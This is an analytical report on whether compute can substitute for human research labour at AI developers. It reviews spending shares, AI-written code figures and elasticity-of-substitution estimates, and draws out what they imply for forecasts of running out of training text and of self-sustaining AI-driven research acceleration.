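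Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost $5 million or $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the figure falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu also give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million over four quarters, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown lists $142 million for the last three of them, so one of the periods may be wrong. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns. Even with these problems, final runs seem unlikely to have made up most of the spending.

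These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because jobs fail or machines sit idle between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues say that Morrison and colleagues (2026) found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

The other 80% or 90% includes both experiments and synthetic data, so it combines compute that tests researchers' ideas with compute that replaces gathered text. The figures also do not show whether a person or an agent designed the experiments, so a high share for experimental compute is consistent with either little or extensive substitution.

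### AI agents and AI-written code

The most direct sign of substitution would be growth in research inference compute, the compute developers use to run AI models on their own research and engineering work. Cunningham and colleagues found no spending figures for it at any developer. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

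The increase is very large, but the share itself is unknown. The share cannot be above 100% now, so it was at most 1% six months earlier. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, in which case agents are still a minor cost, or from 0.5% to 50%, in which case they are the largest. Cunningham and colleagues assume that developers still spend little on research inference compared with staff and experiments. The statement covers only coding, so it may leave out compute for agents that do other research work.

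Some AI developers report what share of their code AI writes, but these figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. According to Chan and colleagues, Google's parent company Alphabet reported in early 2026 that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. This figure is comparable with Anthropic's only if the two companies count code in the same way.

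Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that people write less code than before. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 daily total. Engineers may well write less by hand, though, given the automatic tools and the gaps in tracking.

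Much of the extra code may also be for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes did not replace four years of paid labour.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the research that Claude "leads". This measures the substitution of AI for human labour more directly than a count of lines of code, though the company decides what counts as leading. Its staff survey is more subjective still. In March 2026, 130 research employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures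 AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All the figures on AI-written code and AI-led research come from companies that sell the models, and outsiders cannot check them.

### What would identify substitution

The table lists the main published series and what else would be needed to tell whether compute is replacing labour.

| Published figure | Source | Period | What is missing |
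|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at least 55% of OpenAI's R&D spending, if Microsoft's payments were for compute | Jacobs | 2025 | Researchers' pay and all compute costs, over several years |
| Staff growth of 2 to 3 times a year | Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Separate counts of researchers, engineers and other staff |
| World AI capacity growing 3.3 times a year | Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Each developer's own compute |
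| Final runs at 10% to 23% of research compute spending | Denain and Wu | 2024–2025 | Separate figures for experiments, synthetic data and agents |
| Coding inference share up 100-fold | OpenAI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Six months to July 2026 | The share itself |
| Over 80% of merged code from Claude | Anthropic | May 2026 | Hours of human work on comparable projects |

Spending on research inference compute would be the most useful addition, especially alongside the hours researchers spend on each kind of task. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring those hours with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. If similar projects took fewer hours of coding while spending on agents rose, that would be good evidence of substitution. If coding hours stayed the same and the number of projects grew, agents would be adding to human work. The software would raise privacy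 problems and miss time people spend thinking away from their desks.

An experiment would give stronger evidence than any of these records. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to its research teams, which they acknowledge would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

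The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would have to be very precise. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, doubling compute alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases much better, since output would be 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if σ is 2. But few managers will have seen their compute increase tenfold while their team stayed the same size, so their answers would be mostly guesses.

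## Whether computation and research labour are substitutes

Spending records and headcounts show how much compute and labour developers use, but not how well one could make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for gross substitutes and below 1 for gross complements. Two studies have estimated σ from data on AI research. One estimate is close to 1, and the other is either 2.58 or about zero, depending on how compute is measured.

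### Evidence from computer vision papers

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021 that either classified ImageNet photographs or located objects in MS COCO, another standard image collection. They estimated how much compute each model took and how far it improved on the usual baselines of the time. They measured improvement by the change in ln(accuracy / error), so going from 80% to 84% accuracy counts as much as going from 95% to 96.1%.

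The researchers also needed to measure the human capital of the team behind each model. Citation counts undervalue junior researchers, so the researchers trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict later citations and journal quality from the authors' records. The network had to compress each team's records into a single number, which served as the measure of human capital. On papers outside the training set, this number explained over 55% of the variation in citations and journal quality, four to five times as much as the usual measures.

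They then fitted the formula

progress ∝ (human capital)^γ × (compute)^β

separately for each year's stock of existing knowledge. With both tasks combined, β came out at 0.145 and γ at 0.278, so 1% more compute went with 0.145% faster progress. In the cheapest mix of inputs, compute's share of spending would be β / (β + γ), or 34%. Different versions of the model gave 29% to 44%. American universities spend between 3% and 20% of their research budgets on equipment in most scientific and engineering fields, so deep learning appears to depend much more on capital than other research does. The comparison is a little uneven, because it sets a calculated optimum against what universities actually spend.

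This formula assumes that σ is exactly 1. To test the assumption, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term for the squared gap between the two inputs,

½ × ρ × γ × β × (ln human capital − ln compute)²

where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ. If σ is 1, the term vanishes. If σ is below 1, progress suffers when a team has far more of one input than the other. They re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and the results clustered tightly around 1, slightly above it where they had the most data.

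It would be a strange coincidence if this settled the matter for frontier developers, however, because the study measured something narrower.

The compute figures cover the training of each published model but leave out the failed trials that preceded it. A team that trained a larger version of a known design would count as having made progress, although that is more scaling than research. Human capital has no natural unit, which makes any estimate of σ other than 1 hard to interpret.

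Research Professional News (2024) reported that a later version of the paper, published in *Research Policy*, showed that AI could massively increase the efficiency of research. That conclusion depends on σ being about 1 or higher. If σ were lower, compute's share would shrink as compute became more plentiful, and the gain would fade.

Other work has assumed σ = 1 without testing it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) sets capital's share at 20%, based on staff pay at American research organisations. Computing resources double about every two years, which at that share would double research output about every ten years. AI papers and patents have grown at about that rate, but scores on machine-learning benchmarks have grown much faster. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is because AI's share of all computing has risen, but giving compute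 a share of 34% instead of 20% would also narrow the gap.

### Deriving a regression from developers' budgets

Whitfill and Wu studied developers instead of papers. They assume that research compute K and staff L combine into research effort as

F = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on compute and ρ is again (σ − 1) / σ. A developer that wants a given amount of research effort chooses K and L to make the total cost, rK + wL, as low as possible, where r is the price of compute and w is the wage. The last dollar spent on each input must then add the same amount of research, so the ratio of the two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each adds:

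r / w = a / (1 − a) × (K / L)^(−1/σ)

Solving for K / L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

This is a straight line with slope σ.

The regressions use 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the periods listed in the paper add up to 25. Headcounts include all staff, so the method relies on researchers being a constant fraction of each firm's staff over time. Each firm has its own intercept, so the slope reflects changes within firms over time and not lasting differences between them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

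A possible flaw is that this version counts a FLOP as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they will release, an experiment takes more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run,

E = x × K / T

where T is the compute used to train its released models, and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT / x, and the same derivation leads to

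ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier experiments.

### Cheaper compute, dearer experiments

The same history can support both the view that computation and research labour are substitutes and the view that they are not. In a hypothetical example, the price of compute falls to a tenth over some years and wages double. Over the same period, a developer's training runs and research compute both grow a thousandfold, and its staff grows tenfold.

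| | Input counted as compute | Input counted as frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the input | A tenth | 100 times as high |
| Wage relative to that price | 20 times as high | A fiftieth |
| Amount of the input per employee | 100 times as much | A tenth |
| Implied σ | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In both columns, spending on research compute has risen 100-fold and spending on staff 20-fold. If compute became cheaper and its share of spending still grew, developers must have readily substituted it for staff. If experiments became more expensive and their share still grew, developers must have found them hard to replace with staff. If both kinds of spending had grown equally, σ would have been 1 in both columns.

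Developers' accounts can therefore show whether compute's share of spending has risen, but not which column is right. That depends on whether useful experiments need more compute as frontier models grow.

The first column also leaves out algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let each FLOP do ten times as much experimental work by the end of the period, the effective price of compute falls by a further factor of ten. The implied σ then drops from 1.5 to 1.3, because the same shift in spending results from a much larger change in price.

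### Research compute set at a third of training compute

No developer publishes its research compute by year. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm in every year. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that this means their second estimate "could be badly wrong".

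The algebra shows what goes wrong. Since ln K = ln T − ln 3, training compute now appears on both sides of the second regression. Collecting the terms leaves

ln L = −σ × ln(w / r) + σ × ln T + constant

Research compute no longer appears in the regression, which measures only how headcount changes with relative prices when training compute stays the same. The estimate of −0.10 means that headcount hardly changed. A developer might respond to cheaper compute by running more experiments per training run with the same staff. That would be substitution, but the data cannot show it because the assumption sets this response to zero.

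Suppose that, with training compute held fixed, a 1% rise in w / r led developers to run δ% more frontier experiments. The regression would then return σ − δ instead of σ, so δ would have to be 1.1 for the true σ to be 1. That would be a strong response, but nobody has measured δ. If δ were negative, the true σ would be even lower than the estimate.

The equation also contains σ twice, so the coefficient on training compute gives a second estimate of it. A large difference between the two estimates would cast doubt on the model, but Whitfill and Wu do not report the second. They report that the regression explains 98% of the variation, though much of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

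Measured allocations are far from 1 to 3. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply that these developers spend roughly 3 to 9 dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final training runs. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since OpenAI's "training" spending may well include models it never released. An error of this kind would be harmless if it stayed the same over time, because each firm's constant would absorb it. Only changes in the ratio matter, and the available estimates cover just one or two years.

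Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives some reason to think the ratio did change. It says that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If the same happened inside these four firms, their research compute grew more slowly than the first regression assumes, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

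### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 firm-years | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only, 11 years | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
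| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Researchers may have become more productive, which could have raised both their pay and the compute each of them used. Local wages for skilled workers should affect what a developer pays but not how its research works, so the regression in the last row uses only the part of the price change that follows those wages, and the results are nearly the same.

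The paper describes all of these results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from strong substitutes (above 1) to weak complements (below 1). The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. Every estimate in the second column is close to zero or below it, but they all use the one-third assumption.

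Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They think the first has better data, but argue that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. But training compute is the main component of the quantity the regression is meant to explain, so adding it could change the answer even if the first version were right.

Both versions also assume that developers were free to choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour, which is doubtful for firms that were growing this fast and had to order compute long in advance. Most of the variation comes from a single trend, in which compute got cheaper while the firms and their models got bigger, and many different explanations would fit that trend.

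### Whether experiments limit research

People who expect compute to be the bottleneck argue that researchers can rarely work out in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it, which takes compute. More or better researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, but eventually they will be using the available compute as well as anyone could. After that, progress depends on how many experiments they can run, and new ideas need more experiments as the easy ideas run out.

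For this argument, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought calculated the ceilings that different values of σ would place on AI research if compute stayed fixed and labour grew without limit, with equal weights on both. The last column of the table gives these ceilings, and the other columns follow from the same formula.

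| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Whether σ is 0.71 or 1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but a large difference with a thousand times. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. The right-hand side of the table therefore extrapolates very far beyond any data.

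Forethought gives several other reasons to think that manufacturing is a poor guide. AI researchers often test their ideas on a much smaller model, whereas a washing-machine manufacturer cannot test its ideas on a much smaller factory. Researchers can also stop a failing run early, or make their code more efficient and fit more experiments into the same compute. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Finally, σ tends to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful.

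Experiments support some of this. On *TasteVal*, the best model matched the human experts' scores with less than half their GPU time by choosing its experiments better. But small experiments can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that many of the reinforcement-learning methods that looked best in small runs fell behind with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If the most valuable improvements appear only in large models, researchers need large experiments to find them.

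The historical record counts against a very hard limit. If frontier experiments became scarcer over the past decade and σ were near zero, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. A moderate limit is harder to rule out, because the number of researchers grew. If frontier experiments fell to a tenth while staff grew a hundredfold, then with equal weights, research effort would have halved at a σ of 0.71 and tripled at a σ of 1. Steady progress fits a σ of 1 better. But if part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from training larger models, it could have continued even while research effort fell.

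In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. A value in that range still makes compute and labour weak complements. Its disagreement with Epoch AI is therefore mainly about how much progress researchers could make before the limit began to matter.

### The abacus company

A critic in the online discussion of Forethought's argument objected that the formula treats compute and labour alike, so if unlimited labour can speed up research only sixfold with today's compute, unlimited compute can speed it up only sixfold with today's labour. For an AI company with a modern developer's staff whose only computer is a person with an abacus, the formula seems to imply that a warehouse full of GPUs would speed up research at most sixfold, which is absurd.

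The reply is that the sixfold ceiling assumes equal weights, meaning that 1% more compute and 1% more labour would help equally at the starting point. This is roughly plausible for a developer that pays very high salaries and still wants more chips. It is clearly wrong for the abacus company, where another researcher would be almost useless. The general formula for the ceiling is

ceiling = (weight of the fixed input)^(1/ρ)

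At a σ of 0.71, ρ is −0.4. If labour had a weight of 1% at the abacus company, the ceiling on what more compute could do would be 0.01^(−2.5), or 100,000. This example doesn't refute the formula, but it shows how much the formula's predictions depend on the starting point. But if compute's weight today is 64%, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, the ceiling on what extra labour could do falls from six to three.

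The critic also argues that a σ of 0.71 doesn't fit how AI developers spend their money, and this objection is harder to answer. By a rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and research labour by three or four. If σ were 0.71, compute's weight relative to labour's should have fallen by a factor of 40 to 100. Developers would now have more compute than they could use productively, and would be spending nearly all their money on people. They actually spend more on research compute than on staff.

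Someone who believes in the bottleneck can still defend that view by counting frontier experiments instead of FLOP. The number of frontier experiments has changed much less than FLOP, and since each one costs more than it used to, it makes sense that developers spend more on them. Whitfill and Wu count this way in the second version of their model, which is probably the most defensible form of the objection.

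If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and research labour, were near zero and compute were the bottleneck, faster thinking would hardly help today's developers. But it would greatly help a developer with the same compute whose staff thought ten times more slowly, because that developer could run far more experiments than its staff could use. It would be quite a coincidence if the benefit of faster thinking ran out at about the speed of present-day human researchers.

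### Experiments that could settle the question

The published evidence is still thin. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still lists experimental compute as a possible strong complement to research labour and leaves a full treatment of it to future work.

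Assigning compute and staff to teams at random would remove the main weakness of the existing data, in which prices, model sizes and headcounts all moved together. But the changes would have to be large, because doubling compute raises output by similar amounts whether σ is 0.5 (33%) or 2 (46%). If teams' output typically varied by around 50% for other reasons, distinguishing between these values would take roughly 250 teams in each group. With ten times the compute, the predicted gains differ so much that a handful of teams might be enough. However, few developers would multiply a team's compute by ten for an experiment, and any measure of a research team's output would be open to dispute.

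AI labour would make the test much cheaper. A developer can run ten or a thousand copies of an agent on the same problem, vary their GPU budget separately and repeat the test a week later, none of which is practical with people. *TasteVal* already measures thinking and experiments separately, so it could serve as a starting point. However, the result would apply only to agents on short tasks with clear scores, and compute may substitute for human researchers to a different degree. A short test would also miss the gains from reorganising research around plentiful labour.

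To decide between the two versions of the model, the test should vary experiment size as well as total compute. One group of agents or researchers could spend its budget on a few large runs and another on many small ones, and both would then try their best ideas on a large model. If the second group's ideas worked as well as the first's, the version that counts FLOP would be more accurate than the one that counts frontier experiments.

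The manager survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be cheaper still. Managers would estimate how much progress would increase from doubling each input alone and from doubling both. The last estimate is needed because doubling everything may not double progress, for instance when teams duplicate each other's work. Suppose a manager expects 25% more progress from twice the researchers, 25% from twice the compute and 60% from both. After correcting for the duplication, these answers imply a σ of about 0.8. If the first two answers were 27%, σ would be about 1.1, making the inputs substitutes rather than complements. A survey could therefore probably rule out extreme values such as zero, but not establish whether σ is above or below 1.

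## What substitution implies for forecasts of AI progress

Two well-known forecasts of AI progress depend on how easily computation can replace other inputs. One is that progress will slow when language models run out of human-written text to train on. This forecast would be weaker if compute could easily replace text. The other is that AI systems will take over so much research that progress keeps accelerating even without additional human researchers or chips, which requires that compute can easily replace researchers.

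### When text runs out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated how much text existed and projected how much the largest training runs would need. One projection extended the past growth of datasets, and the other applied the Chinchilla rule to expected future compute. Both gave a median date of 2024 for running out of high-quality text, with 90% intervals ending in 2025. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040. Some of the team also gave their own estimates of the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, which averaged about 20%.

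The forecast for high-quality text was right in a narrow sense. It put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. But there was no obvious slowdown, because the usable stock was much larger than the forecast assumed. The researchers had counted good text as roughly half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised their estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text several times raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

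The 2024 revision starts with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, at roughly 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens. They assume that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use and that training on it repeatedly makes it worth 3 to 5 times as much. Middle values of 20% and 4 give about 400 trillion tokens. In their summary of the paper, they give around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

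The largest datasets in 2024 contained about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, 40-fold growth takes ln 40 / ln 2.4 = 4.2 years, ending in 2028, the median date in the revised forecast. The 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule prescribes would bring the median date forward to 2027, and 100 times as many would have brought it forward to 2025. Some small models use about 100 times as many, but the largest usually stay closer to the rule.

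It is too early to judge the revised forecast, and the public evidence is thin. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 2.4 times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 a year earlier. But earlier Qwen models generated an unknown share of Qwen3's tokens, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on only 15.5 trillion the same year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The revised forecast assumes that past trends continue, but developers have already begun to replace human-written text with synthetic data and verifiable rewards. This makes the forecast hard to test, because a developer that replaces enough text with compute may never use up the stock.

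Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately either, since developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models by at most about as much as using 100 times more compute with enough text to match, or roughly three years of progress if compute grows fivefold a year. Private messages and social media could raise the total stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the date when text runs out by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

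### How much time better data efficiency buys

Suppose developers learn to get the same performance from a fifth of the text. The existing stock then lasts until demand has grown by another factor of five. If demand grows by a factor of g each year, the date moves back by

delay = ln 5 / ln g

years. At 2.4 times a year, the delay is 1.8 years, which moves the median from 2028 to about 2030. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases, none of which come from Villalobos and colleagues. The outer columns use the ends of their 95% interval for past growth in datasets.

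| Text needed for the same performance | Delay if demand grows 1.86 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 3.02 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| A fifth | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| A hundredth | 7.4 years | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |

Kim and colleagues projected that their ensembles could reduce the text needed by at most about fivefold, and a developer training on the whole web would probably run short of compute before reaching that limit. After filtering, the web contains around 100 trillion different tokens. Since compute rises with the square of the dataset's size, training their five-model ensemble, which needed 3.75 times less text, would take about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest training run of 2028 to use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even if that figure grew fivefold each year, it would not reach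 the required level until about 2032. Methods that need less compute, such as rephrasing, are more likely to help by 2028.

Yearly reductions in the text needed to train models could indefinitely postpone the date when training text runs out. If the 2.5-fold saving in compute that better algorithms bring each year came entirely from needing less text, it would slightly outpace the growth in demand. But datasets grew 2.4-fold a year even as algorithms improved. Developers seem to have used the improvements to build better models instead of saving text, so only faster improvement than in the past would clearly delay the date.

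### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which add to research effort, which finds more algorithms. But new ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates only if the models add effort faster than the difficulty rises, which requires

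return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little compute it needs to reach a given capability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

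They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, so capability also rises by 6.5 points for each unit of ln(algorithmic efficiency).

There is almost no evidence for the middle term, so they work out how large it would have to be:

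1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. At just over 15% per point, that raises research effort by 1%, which produces another 1% improvement in algorithms. If a point raises research effort by more than that, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

Their estimate for today is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a factor of four over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.6. To reach the threshold over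 the same 16 points, staff would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive.

The true figure may well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it came from people using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Staff time is also only one input to research. If its share is 35%, a fourfold gain in its productivity multiplies research effort by 4^0.35 = 1.6, or 3% per point.

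But an average over 16 points could hide faster recent gains. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other two numbers unchanged.

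| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training, used in their calculation | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

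At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to make progress self-sustaining, so the conclusion that it is not yet self-sustaining is plausible but not secure.

### How shortages would weaken the loop

Because the condition is a product, a sharp fall in any one term can break the loop. A shortage of human labour would reduce how much research effort increases as AI capability improves, because better coding agents add little while people still have to choose the problems.

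Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate this term, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents by a number that compares better agents with more agents. Older studies estimate that number at 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. At 0.3, agents would have to take about half of research spending for the term to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even all of it would fall slightly short. Developers probably still spend much less than half on agents, so this method also puts the term below the threshold today.

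A shortage of experimental compute would also reduce the effect of extra labour on research effort. Suppose labour and experiments start with equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. At first, 1% more labour raises research effort by 0.5%. Once AI has multiplied labour tenfold with no increase in experiments, another 1% adds only 0.09%. If σ were 1, it would still add 0.5%. Estimates of σ for AI research are too uncertain to show which value is closer to the truth.

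A shortage of good data would reduce the effect of better algorithms on capability, because a more efficient training method helps less if the model has already learned most of what its data can teach. If that effect fell by half, each ECI point would have to add 31% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite opposing views on how likely this is. One is that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage should not hold it back. The other, from Beren Millidge, is that most algorithmic progress consists of improvements to the data, such as better filtering and better material for later stages of training. Filtering may provide only a one-time gain, but AI could help produce the training material.

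Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needed no compute, the other would still need as much as before, so total efficiency could at most double.

### Two models with different assumptions about automation

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to get done. The share that only humans can do shrinks as AI models improve. The paper estimates this share from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If METR's tasks represent research work, each doubling automates about 60% of the tasks that only humans could still do, so the human-only share falls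 from 100% to 40%, then to 16%, but never reaches zero.

Progress accelerates indefinitely in this model only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Efficiency means how much work AI does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is limited by how fast people finish the tasks that only they can do. With the paper's σ of 0.61, research could be at most about 10 times as fast when AI does 60% of the tasks, even if the AI works instantly. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks.

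The paper turns each requirement into a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by that of research labour, both in logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return is 3.45, well above the minimum. When the paper varied its inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases, so in this model slow efficiency gains are a more likely obstacle than tasks that AI cannot do.

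Chan and colleagues instead ask what would happen once AI can do all of the research. Better software then adds proportionally to the automated workforce, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take

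4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start. The same formula reaches infinite progress less than two months later, so it cannot hold for long, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It also implies that software quality would double about every two weeks, whereas a large training run can currently take three months or more. Developers would have to find much faster ways to improve their models.

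All three models put the return to research at probably around 1 or somewhat higher. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much research effort better algorithms will add.

| Model | Extra research effort from 1% better algorithms | Return to research | Result with no growth in compute or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.6%, from recent productivity gains | 1 | Progress does not yet sustain itself |
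| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Approaches 1% if automation is fast enough | 1.07 | Acceleration in 49% of cases |
| Chan and colleagues | 1%, from full automation | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ten times as fast within about 1.5 years |

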